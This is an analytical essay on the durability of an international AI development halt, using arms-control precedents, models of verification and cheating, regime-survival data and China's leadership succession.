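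Leitenberg dates the Soviet decision to cheat to the end of 1971, when the Communist Party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of the country's programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, can only place it between 1969 and 1972 because the records are still secret. On either account, the leadership chose to break the convention at about the time it agreed to join, so no later change of leader or circumstances explains the violation. Nobody could check compliance, so a government that meant to cheat could sign as easily as an honest one.

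The programme ran for about two decades. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants could have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how much of the work took place under civilian cover, in institutes of the agriculture and health ministries and in a supposedly pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the leadership made its decisions.

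Western governments had an early clue. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions in 1980 but could not send anyone to look. Beyond consultations, the convention allowed only a complaint to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The MIRI draft would leave a similar gap by requiring consensus for challenge inspections, although it would also give each side its own monitoring. Proof of the Soviet programme came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its main institutes, defected to Britain.

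The Soviet biological weapons programme continued after it was exposed. American and British officials pressed Moscow about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied that it existed, while his military officials habitually lied to him. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and promised to end it, but left the same officers in their posts. Talks on access to the military sites collapsed in 1996, and three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

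The Soviet Union was a party-based autocracy, and Brezhnev's colleagues could have removed him, as they had removed Khrushchev. The insiders who knew about the programme mostly wanted it, although the theory that insiders restrain a leader would lead us to expect some resistance. Zilinskas writes that Soviet biology had fallen behind, and that biologists used the military's interest to bring genetic engineering into the country. Strong institutions, which can help a state keep a promise when its leaders change, also kept this violation going through three changes of leader.

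### North Korea's exit

North Korea first cheated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later left it. It joined in 1985 under Kim Il Sung, whose family has ruled the country ever since. In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that the country's declaration of its plutonium didn't match their samples. The agency had also received intelligence from member states, and in early 1993 it demanded a special inspection. North Korea responded by giving notice that it would withdraw, then suspended the notice a day before it was due to take effect.

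In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel and new reactors, but it later pursued uranium enrichment in secret. The deal collapsed after American officials confronted the North Koreans about this in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty with almost no warning, claiming that only one day remained on the withdrawal notice it had given in 1993. Finke reports that it blamed American hostility and an IAEA resolution, and that many other members still don't recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

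By 2003 North Korea had been violating the Non-Proliferation Treaty for years, so other governments learned little about its intentions from its withdrawal that they didn't already suspect. The withdrawal did end the inspections. Libya also violated the treaty for decades but never withdrew. A regime that can hide its violations has little reason to withdraw until it is caught.

### The INF Treaty

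The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each country's inspectors visited the other's bases and watched it destroy missiles, but the visits ended in 2001, as the treaty had scheduled. American officials say Russia began testing a forbidden cruise missile around 2008. By their account, it fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile launcher, so neither kind of test looked like a violation by itself.

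Barack Obama's administration publicly accused Russia in July 2014 of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania. Donald Trump gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the United States left six months later. According to Scher and colleagues, Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty either.

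The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty. If American findings are right, Russia had by then been violating the treaty for about a decade, under a president whose rule specialists usually classify as personalist. A record of announced withdrawals may therefore make democracies look worse at keeping treaties than they are, because some of their withdrawals respond to violations that the other side never admitted.

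The case also shows how slowly a government can react. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out an opponent's cheating, because it wants to protect the arms control process, and keeps to an agreement long after the opponent has stopped. About six years passed between the first Russian tests and the public accusation, and just over five more before the exit. Analysts needed some of that time to recognise the pattern of tests, and diplomats spent some of it trying to bring Russia back into compliance. Under a halt on AI, both might have less time.

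### Secret work in democracies

Democracies hide forbidden or doubtful work too. In 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000 without declaring it. They had made about 0.2 grams, some of it enriched to 77%, which is close to weapons grade. Other scientists had separated a small amount of plutonium in 1982, when a general ruled the country. The government said it had not known about the experiments. It disclosed them after accepting stronger inspection rules, which made discovery more likely. The agency's board expressed serious concern but didn't refer the country to the Security Council.

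In September 2001, the *New York Times* revealed three secret American biodefence projects. The Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ plant in Nevada from commercial equipment, to see whether terrorists could do the same. It was also planning to make a strain of anthrax that might defeat vaccines. Officials called the work defensive and therefore legal. Some arms control experts disagreed about the bomblet, because the Biological Weapons Convention bans equipment designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes. The government had also left the projects out of the yearly declarations that members make to build confidence.

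American deception may have encouraged the Soviet programme. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme. The National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that the messages may have strengthened Soviet suspicions. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials, concluded that they did not affect Moscow's decision to cheat.

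The violations differed enormously in scale. South Korea's scientists enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium, when a bomb needs many kilograms, while the Soviet Union could have produced thousands of tons of germs. The democracies' projects also came to light more readily, because these countries had a free press and wanted good standing with inspectors. However, we can compare only the programmes that were exposed. A list made in 1988 would have omitted the Soviet programme, and a list made today may omit others.

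During a halt, even a small project might do harm. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and they expect intelligence agencies to notice a secret effort with many researchers and chips. But a few people working on a new training method with ordinary hardware could escape notice. A democracy's elected leaders might not know about such a project, just as South Korea's government said it had not known about nuclear experiments in its laboratories.

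### How much time a secret breach leaves

If a partner resumes development openly, the others can resume too, but a secret programme leaves them only the response window, the time they have to act before the cheater gains a decisive advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how that window changes during a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The scenario draws on the AI Futures Project's work and begins when AI systems can already automate machine-learning engineering.

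The follower advances by doing its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and at first provides 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops and the follower continues, the follower has less and less to copy, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

In a mutual pause the gap between the two countries stays the same, but the number of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that began cheating on the first day would need 12 months to catch up. One that waited two years would start with far more computing power and need only 5.74 months. Gan's response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart, which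 is zero in the main example.

Gan then asks when each country would prefer to comply. In the example, a working pause is worth 2.5 points to each country and an open race 1 point. A successful secret breakout is worth 3.2 to the cheater and leaves the victim with 0.6. If the victim finds out in time, it resumes development, and both get the 1 point of an open race. Cheating therefore stops being attractive once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%.

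The countries fund monitoring that uncovers a secret programme at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The chance of at least one finding within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so reaching 32% requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*. Each unit of *m* lowers each country's payoff by 27 points. Neither country will give up more than 1.5 points, the pause's advantage over a race, so *m* can't exceed about 0.056. The two limits on *m* are equal when the window is 6.89 months.

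| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring | Better than a race (1 point)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth, so at least one of the two countries would no longer agree to it. Even before then, a country that cheated under the minimum level of monitoring would succeed about 68% of the time.

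The date when cooperation fails depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs without evidence, and took the lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep cooperation possible through month 31.8, near the end of the planned 36 months, and doubling it would rule out cooperation from the start. If the leader needed two months to restart, cooperation would fail at month 10.9. Cooperation would remain possible until month 25.5 if both countries did verified safety research during the pause. If the countries had equal computing power, a follower still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would work at the original monitoring cost.

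For a halt lasting decades, it matters more that the response window is shrinking than when it reaches zero. The window keeps shrinking as long as computing power grows. If the parties also stopped adding chips and improving them, the window in Gan's model would stop shrinking. The MIRI draft would ban research on more efficient chips but track new chips rather than stop their manufacture, so it would only slow the shrinking.

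### Open exit compared with a secret breach

Gan's payoffs also allow a rough comparison of open withdrawal and secret violation. If one country withdraws openly and both then race, the country that wanted to keep the pause drops from 2.5 points to 1. If its partner cheats successfully, it drops to 0.6. Open withdrawal therefore causes about four-fifths of the loss caused by successful cheating. Different payoffs would change that fraction, but anyone who thinks the race itself is the main danger should fear open withdrawal nearly as much as secret violation.

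Gan also tests a version with the much higher risks of the underlying scenario, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe and a 36-month pause carries 2.3%. At first, the leader would rather let the follower overtake it than restart, so its threat to respond would not be credible and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation is then possible until month 10.4. Supporters of a halt tend to believe that a race would be very dangerous, so detecting a breach would be of limited use to them unless they had some response other than joining the race.

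### When one country is harder to watch

Gan's model doesn't include type of government, and both countries in it buy the same monitoring. Suppose instead that the follower is a closed country, where the same spending uncovers a secret programme at only 80% of the normal rate. Monitoring would then deter cheating only while the follower's window was at least about 8.6 months, instead of 6.89. The window shrinks to that length after about 12 months, so cooperation would end seven months earlier. At half the normal rate, monitoring would never deter cheating, because the window would have to be almost 13.8 months and it is never longer than 12.

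To stay ahead, the leader has to discover the secret programme and restart its own work before the follower catches up. If detection and restarting took five months in total, the leader could still respond in time two years into the pause. If they took nine months because the follower hid its work well, the leader could respond in time on the first day of the pause but not after a year.

The risk of secret violation is the best argument for worrying more about closed governments, and it applies to party-based autocracies as well as personalist ones. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention was signed before a defector revealed it. Foreign intelligence would probably find a forbidden training run much sooner, because training a frontier model needs a large data centre that uses a lot of power. Hidden research would be harder to detect,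 as the Soviet programme was.

### The terms of leaving

Governments usually want a way out of an agreement that affects their security, and its terms influence whether they leave openly or cheat. Finke surveyed how earlier treaties end, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found that none defines when its purpose has been achieved and the restrictions can lapse. Most of their exit terms cover how a single state may leave. The ABM Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and others let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The Biological Weapons Convention has the same clause, but no member has ever used it, and the Soviet Union violated the convention from the time it joined until the Soviet state dissolved.

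Finke recommends a similar clause for an AI agreement, with four months' notice. This is meant to give members time to stay ahead of an outside country that had been far behind but has acquired enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that could leave within that time could respond before the outsider finished. The notice period would be shorter than those in about 72% of 86 other international agreements. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

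The MIRI draft would make leaving much harder. Article XV keeps the extraordinary-events test but requires 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing country would have to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. After it left, other countries could still sabotage or bomb its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these conditions go beyond those they readily found in past treaties. They also concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

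A government that wants to resume development would be unlikely to give notice under Article XV, since it would lose the chips it needs. It could stay in the agreement and cheat, or announce its exit and refuse to surrender anything. Nobody could force the United States or China to comply without risking war between nuclear powers. Finke's easier terms would probably lead to more open exits and fewer secret violations. Scher and colleagues mention two ways to make refusal harder, besides switches that would let each country shut down the other's chips. Chips could need regular licences from several countries to keep working, or members could put important AI facilities in third countries that would seize them if their owner left.

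An open exit under either proposal would also help the other parties if inspectors stayed during the notice period. The inspectors would notice if the departing country resumed large training runs, and its partners would have time to prepare. The shorter notice period would be enough for a partner that had kept its chips and staff ready.

### When inspection threatens security

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the inspection needed to deter secret violations can itself prevent an agreement. In their model, one state can arm secretly and another monitors it. To deter cheating, monitoring must be stricter the faster the state could arm and the greater the advantage it would gain. But monitoring also reveals other military secrets, and beyond some point it gives the monitoring state enough of an advantage that it would rather attack or arm than keep the agreement.

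The agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but no more than the monitored state can safely accept. If deterrence requires more than that, no deal is possible, even though both states would gain from one. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the states could always agree, because they could increase monitoring until it deterred cheating, however tempting cheating was.

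Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Without full inspections, Washington couldn't be sure that the weapons were gone, and this doubt contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, which would have needed inspections. Their three main cases, Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War, account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

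They expect this problem to be worse for closed states. Inspectors learn little that they could not learn elsewhere if private companies own the sites and newspapers report freely on public affairs, but every visit risks exposing something if the military owns the sites and the government hides its weaknesses. A closed government is therefore harder to monitor from outside and has more to fear from letting monitors in. Gan's model leaves out the risk of exposure because its monitoring costs include only money and other resources.

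The MIRI draft would create security risks for both leading powers. Each would give the other a list of its large data centres, and the draft would allow military strikes on data centres in an emergency, so a government that feared an attack would be giving its rival a list of targets. Inspectors might also learn how to steal or sabotage the models inside. The draft proposes developing devices that report only how chips are being used, which could avoid some of this risk, but the first inspections would rely on people with physical access.

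The balance between transparency and security can change. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on intermediate-range missiles in their first round of talks. By the second round, Gorbachev had come to power, and he accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had resisted. By Coe and Vaynman's account, both sides saw inspections as less threatening in that round. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that leadership transitions and other domestic upheaval can open the way to arms control, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*. If so, a new leader can sometimes make a halt possible.

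Gorbachev let American inspectors monitor a Soviet missile factory from 1988. In the following years he falsely told American and British leaders that his country had no biological weapons programme, and the inspectors had no right to look for one. If a halt let inspectors into data centres but not research laboratories, a government could openly comply in the data centres while secretly breaking the halt in the laboratories.

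## How the risk adds up over decades

A government that would almost certainly keep a halt in any single year may still be unlikely to keep it for thirty. If the chance of a breach is 1% a year, the halt has a 74% chance of lasting thirty years. At 2% a year the chance falls to 55%, and at 5% to 21%. Critics of elections and critics of one-man rule disagree about which kind of government poses the larger risks, and a short formula shows which assumptions determine the answer.

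### A twenty-year example

A change of leader endangers the promise once, when the new leader decides what to do with it. A secret violation can begin in any year. Let *p* be the chance that a change of leader ends the halt, *n* the number of such changes, *h* the chance that a secret violation begins in a given year, and *T* the length of the halt in years. If these risks stay constant and don't affect one another, the probability that a government keeps its promise throughout is

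survival = (1 − *p*)^*n* × (1 − *h*)^*T*

Suppose a halt is meant to last twenty years, with all the numbers here assumed for illustration. In the democracy, the governing party changes five times, each change has a 5% chance of ending the halt, and nobody cheats in secret. The probability that it keeps the halt is 0.95^5, or 0.77. In the personalist autocracy, there is one succession, which has a 40% chance of ending the halt, and the risk of secret violation is 1% a year. The probability that it keeps the halt is 0.60 × 0.99^20, or 0.49. The agreement needs both governments, so if their risks are independent, it lasts with probability 0.77 × 0.49, or 0.38.

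The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Democracy | Personalist autocracy | Both keep the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Three changes of party instead of five | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 15% risk at each change of party | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| The democracy also has a 1% yearly risk of secret violation | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| 10% risk at the succession | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
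| No succession within twenty years | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 3% yearly risk of secret violation in the autocracy | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The ranking reverses in two of these rows. The democracy does worse if each change of party carries a risk above about 13%, or if the autocrat stays in power for the whole period. If he is replaced, the autocracy does better only if the succession carries a risk below about 5.4%. Doubt about secret violations affects the ranking less. Even if the autocracy never cheated, its one dangerous succession would leave it at 0.60.

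Much therefore depends on whether 5% is a fair figure for a change of party. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel found that democracies did not break more alliances when a new coalition took over, which suggests a low figure for ordinary agreements. But the American presidency changed party five times from 2001 to 2025, and three of those changes led to the United States leaving a prominent agreement. If a halt became as partisan as the Iran deal, 13% would look optimistic.

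A party-based autocracy could do about as well as the democracy. If we again assume the inputs, with three changes of leader each carrying a 2% risk and the same 1% yearly risk of secret violation, it would keep the halt with probability 0.77.

### When the risks are linked

Multiplying 0.77 by 0.49 is correct only if the two governments' failures are independent, but a single event could tempt both. If researchers found a much cheaper way to train powerful systems, Washington and Beijing would both have more to gain by resuming. Failures would then tend to happen in the same circumstances, and the agreement's chance of surviving would be higher than the product. That chance ranges from 0.26, if the two never fail in the same circumstances, to 0.49, if the democracy fails only in circumstances where the autocracy also fails.

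Fear can also raise the risks themselves. Suppose the autocracy's leaders expect every new president to abandon the halt, so their yearly risk of secret violation rises from 1% to 3% in each of the five years when the White House changes hands. The autocracy's probability of keeping the halt then drops to 0.44, and the probability that both countries keep it drops to 0.34, even though no president has left the halt and the democracy is as reliable as before.

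The yearly rate for secret violation is a simplification. The Soviet Union decided to cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention at about the time it agreed to join, so that risk did not build up each year. A 20% chance that a partner cheats from the first day is about the same total risk as a 1% yearly chance over twenty years. Over thirty years the yearly chance is the greater risk, because it keeps accumulating.

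### How long leaders and regimes last

The party in the White House changed eleven times between 1945 and 2025, about once every seven years. At that pace a twenty-year halt would face three changes, which gives the democracy 0.86 in the example. Five changes would require the presidency to switch parties at every election in the period, as it did in 2016, 2020 and 2024.

Personalist rulers can stay in power for decades. Muammar Gaddafi ruled Libya for 42 years, Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Zaire for almost 32 and Saddam Hussein was president of Iraq for nearly 24. A ruler who signs a twenty-year halt early in such a reign might still be in power when it ends, while one who signs at seventy-five almost certainly would not. For a treaty partner, the ruler's age may be a better guide than his regime type to whether the halt will outlast him. Party-based autocracies can change leaders on schedule,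 as Mexico did every six years while the same party held power.

The regime may also fall. In Geddes's original 1999 data, the military regimes that had ended had lasted about 9 years on average, the personalist ones 15 and the one-party ones 23. If regimes fell at a constant rate, 11% of military regimes, 26% of personalist ones and 42% of one-party ones would last twenty years. These figures are too low, especially for one-party regimes, because about half of those were still in power when Geddes counted and so were left out of the average.

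In 2014 Geddes, Wright and Frantz published a larger dataset of 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, which records separately whether a leader fell and whether his ruling group fell too. Fewer than half of the leadership changes brought down the regime. That matters for the assumed 40% risk at a succession, because a new leader from the same ruling group is less likely to disown a promise than a rebel who has just overthrown that group.

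Death in office is the mildest case. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that the regime survived in 92% of the 79 cases in which an autocrat died in office between 1946 and 2014. A 40% risk therefore looks high for a natural death and more plausible for a coup or a revolution. The promise can still lapse while the regime survives, because a personalist ruler's heir inherits few institutions that would hold him to it.

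Military and personalist regimes also end differently. Geddes argued that officers who govern can return to their barracks with their careers intact, so they often negotiate their exit, as Brazil's generals did in 1985. A personalist ruler and his circle have no such fallback and tend to fight on. Rebels drove out Mobutu in 1997 and killed Gaddafi in 2011. During a halt, a collapse of that kind would leave inspectors without a government to deal with and might leave data centres under the control of whoever held the area.

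### When the type of government changes

About half of the autocratic regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy, so a partner waiting for democracy to replace a dictator could easily be disappointed. Some democratised, and a few of those became easier partners. Argentina and Brazil ran nuclear programmes outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty under military rule. Their generals signed a first cooperation agreement in 1980, but elected governments opened the sites to each other, set up a joint inspection agency in 1991 and joined the treaty, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

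Democracies can become less democratic and then leave treaties they had joined. Venezuela was a democracy when it ratified the American Convention on Human Rights in 1977. It gave notice of withdrawal in 2012, after Hugo Chávez had spent years concentrating power in the presidency.

The formula handles such a change badly, because it makes dictatorship look safer than it is when the comparison ends before the dictator dies. For example, a democracy under a halt might have two changes of party in ten years, after which an elected president removes the checks on his power and rules alone for ten more. With the earlier inputs, its probability of keeping the halt for twenty years is 0.82, compared with 0.77 for a country that stayed democratic. The figure is higher because he has cancelled the elections and his own succession hasn't come yet. Over thirty years, including his succession, the probability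 is 0.44, compared with 0.70 for a democracy with seven changes of party.

### A plan built around an expected breakdown

The AI Futures Project designed its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published online on 9 July 2026 (TIMEWELL, 2026), partly because it doesn't expect an agreement to last for decades. The scenario describes what the group thinks should happen, not what it thinks will happen. The group expects superintelligence in 2030 unless both governments act.

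*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (thezvi, 2026) recounts the scenario, in which AI dominates the 2028 presidential election and the new president makes a deal with China in 2029. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the deal would work. The two countries take joint control of new chips, trace existing ones and move them into data centres that the other country's auditors can inspect. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger systems under a ceiling that both governments raise together. Around 2035 they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts and put those systems to work on alignment. If that succeeds, AI takes over safeguards such as control of nuclear weapons around 2040, while people continue to make policy.

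The authors call a full shutdown Plan S. They are sympathetic to it, and one of them wrote in the AI Futures Project's online discussion that it might even be better than Plan A. But they think it would probably break down before anyone had used the time well. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons for not going too slowly:

- Arms agreements end. The Iran deal lasted barely two years. The START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons held for decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023.
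- The authors expect inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that a government using the hidden 1.5% could reach a decisive lead after somewhat more than a decade.
- Training keeps getting cheaper, and once a university-sized computer can produce a dangerous system, no inspector can find them all.
- Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers continue while the world waits for AI that might reduce them.

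The START precedent can support the opposite conclusion. New START, the last of the treaties, expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026). By then, either START I or New START had been in force since 1994, except for a gap of just over a year, through five changes of party in the White House. Few supporters of a long halt would be dissatisfied if it lasted thirty years. However, the treaties limited arsenals that both sides already considered large enough, so complying was easier than giving up a new technology.

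Plan A is a short commitment only if alignment research succeeds on time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research, though aligned AIs might finish it in a few years. If the problem remained unsolved in 2040, the pause could continue indefinitely, and the risk would add up as it does in any long halt.

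### The 48% estimate

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the project's own analysis gives its agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. The project gives its probabilities in a supplement on the decline of the deal. According to TIMEWELL, it was still revising its supplements in September, so the number may have changed.

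The estimate combines the risk that the agreement dissolves with the risk that it continues on paper but no longer restrains anyone much. One of the scenario's authors has put the combined risk at 35 to 40% for the first five years, split about equally between the two. He presents this as a personal judgement with wide margins of error.

At a constant rate, a 48% risk per decade equals about 6.3% a year. An agreement would then have a 27% chance of remaining intact for twenty years and a 14% chance for thirty. Plan A needs to remain intact for only about eleven years, from 2029 to 2040, and would have a 49% chance of doing so. If half of the yearly risk came from outright dissolution, about 52% of such agreements would still exist after twenty years, many of them in name only.

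The failure rate may not be constant, however. If the risk is about 37.5% in the first five years and 48% over ten, an agreement that has survived five years has only about a 17% chance of failing in the next five. If that slower rate continues, the chance of survival is 36% at twenty years and 25% at thirty, which is still poor but much better than the 27% and 14% that a constant rate gives. Risks often fall like this because the weakest agreements break first, and officials and companies adapt to the ones that remain. But in Gan's model the response window shrinks each year, which would make cheating more attractive as a halt aged.

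### Why a late breakdown could be worse

A breakdown in year fifteen may also do more harm than one in year two. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines this risk in the AI Futures Project's plan, which restrains software while the stock of chips grows. It considers an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves very quickly. On the project's figures, total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion after a breakdown in 2033 would therefore be about 25 times faster than one in 2030. After a breakdown in 2040 it would be about 600 times faster, so a process that would have taken a year in 2030 could finish within a day.

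Plan A tries to remove this danger by making each side's data centres easy for the other to destroy. American data centres would stand in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and a breach would leave both countries with roughly the chips they had before the deal. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the destruction. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres would lose its own in return, along with much of an economy that had come to depend on them, and a president who had not made the deal might not believe in it strongly enough to accept that loss. Forethought leans towards freezing the number of chips first and letting software improve slowly, because a government can add chips later far more easily than it can persuade people to destroy them.

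One reader in the AI Futures Project's discussion proposed going further and dismantling the factories that make advanced chips, so that diplomats could restore a failed agreement during the ten to twenty years that rebuilding would take. The halt could then survive a failure, which improves the odds more than any plausible reduction in the yearly risk. One of the scenario's authors replied that a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would give its owner little advantage under Plan A, but might give a large one if the world had scrapped its other chips. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project succeeds under Plan A at less than 10%. Spread over eleven years, 10% is slightly under 1% a year, close to the figure assumed for the personalist autocracy. But the estimate covers only covert projects that succeed, and a failed one could still end the agreement if inspectors found it.

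### Whether AI would keep autocracies in power

All the data on how long regimes last come from a time before advanced AI. In *Can democracy survive AI?*, a 2025 column in the Oman Observer, the political scientist Ian Bremmer argues that the technology could change how long they last. Two decades ago he drew a J-shaped curve of stability against openness, in which mature democracies are stable because they are open, consolidated autocracies are stable because they are closed, and countries in between are the least stable. He thinks the internet once favoured open societies, but that data collection and surveillance now favour closed ones. He expects both very closed and very open societies to become more fragile at first as AI spreads. Later, if a few owners control the best models, he expects closed systems to become more stable than open ones, and the United States to drift towards a more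 top-down system.

If Bremmer is right, a personalist ruler would face fewer coups and revolts, and the probability that he keeps the example's halt would rise from 0.49 towards 0.82, the figure for a reign without a succession. That would help the halt only if he wanted to keep it. Bremmer offers a forecast, without data on how long regimes survive. His argument also depends on models continuing to improve. A full halt would leave rulers with roughly the surveillance tools they have now, while Plan A would let those tools improve until about 2035.

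## The United States and China as they stand

The United States and China, the two countries a halt needs most, do not fit neatly into the categories of democracy and autocracy. China is a party-based autocracy, but Xi Jinping has removed most of the people who could restrain him. Some of the sharpest changes in US AI policy have come between elections, even though Donald Trump leads a democracy.

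### How far Xi rules alone

Geddes, Wright and Frantz classify China as a party-based autocracy. Their data, like Way and Weeks's, end before Xi became general secretary of the Communist Party in 2012, so neither study gives him a score. The eight indicators behind the yearly scores in *How Dictatorships Work* still suggest how he would score. Six of them cover whether a leader controls the security services, military promotions, high appointments and the party's executive committee, whether that committee merely approves his decisions, and whether he purges officers. Specialists would probably answer yes to most of these for Xi. He does not meet the other two, because he neither founded the ruling party nor created an armed force loyal to himself.

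The armed forces provide the clearest evidence. The Central Military Commission, which commands them, had seven members after the 2022 party congress. By October 2026 purges had reduced it to two, including Xi, according to Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026).

In March 2018 China's legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the two-term limit on the presidency. The presidency carries little power of its own. Xi rules because he leads the party and commands the armed forces, and no law ever limited his terms in those posts. But his predecessor, Hu Jintao, had given up the party leadership after ten years, and many officials expected Xi to do the same until the vote made it clear that he meant to stay.

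In 2018 the political scientist Susan Shirk described the change as a return to personalistic rule. Joseph Fewsmith, another scholar of Chinese politics, argued in 2021 that the party's rules had never constrained its leaders as much as outsiders believed, and that earlier leaders also depended on placing allies in key posts. If Fewsmith is right, the party's institutions would protect a halt less than the label "party-based" implies, even under a more modest successor.

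Xi dominates the party, but he is still frustrated that its officials don't carry out his orders, even though his anti-corruption drive has caught thousands of them in 14 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese Communist Party's fifth plenum* (2026). A halt may therefore be weak both because nobody could stop Xi from breaking it and because he couldn't make everyone else keep it.

### Who comes after him

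Xi is likely to win a fourth term at the next party congress in autumn 2027, when he will be 74. That term would bring him to twenty years as leader. The party has begun to choose the 2,360 delegates to the congress. It will reject any candidate it considers politically unfit, whatever his other merits (HeadTopics, *시진핑, 2027년 당대회서 4연임 유력…중국 권력 구조 변화*, 2026).

Nobody has emerged as Xi Jinping's heir. Fakti.bg's *Xi Jinping knows what kind of successor he is looking for* summarises an article by the Chinese writer Deng Yuwen, who notes that Xi has removed several potential successors and doubts that a new one will appear before the congress. Deng does see a new generation rising, with officials born between 1964 and 1969 taking over as provincial party secretaries and people born in the 1970s becoming governors.

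A twenty-year halt signed in 2028 would end in 2048, the year Xi turns 95, so a successor would almost certainly have to keep it for part of that time. With the 1% yearly risk of secret violation assumed earlier, China's chance of keeping its promise is 0.80 if Xi's succession carries the 2% risk assumed for a party-based autocracy, and 0.49 if it carries the 40% risk assumed for a personalist one. Deng's younger officials are a reason to expect a chance nearer 0.80, since the party would have experienced people to choose from, but without an heir, rivals may fight over the post.

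China has been through one such succession, after Mao Zedong died in September 1976. His chosen heir, Hua Guofeng, had Mao's closest allies arrested within a month, and about two years later lost control to Deng Xiaoping. The Communist Party ruled throughout, but Deng reversed much of Mao's economic policy, and in 1992 China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Mao's government had denounced. A dominant leader's successor can thus change course without a change of regime, and the next such change may not favour arms control as this one did.

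### How a moratorium would fare in China

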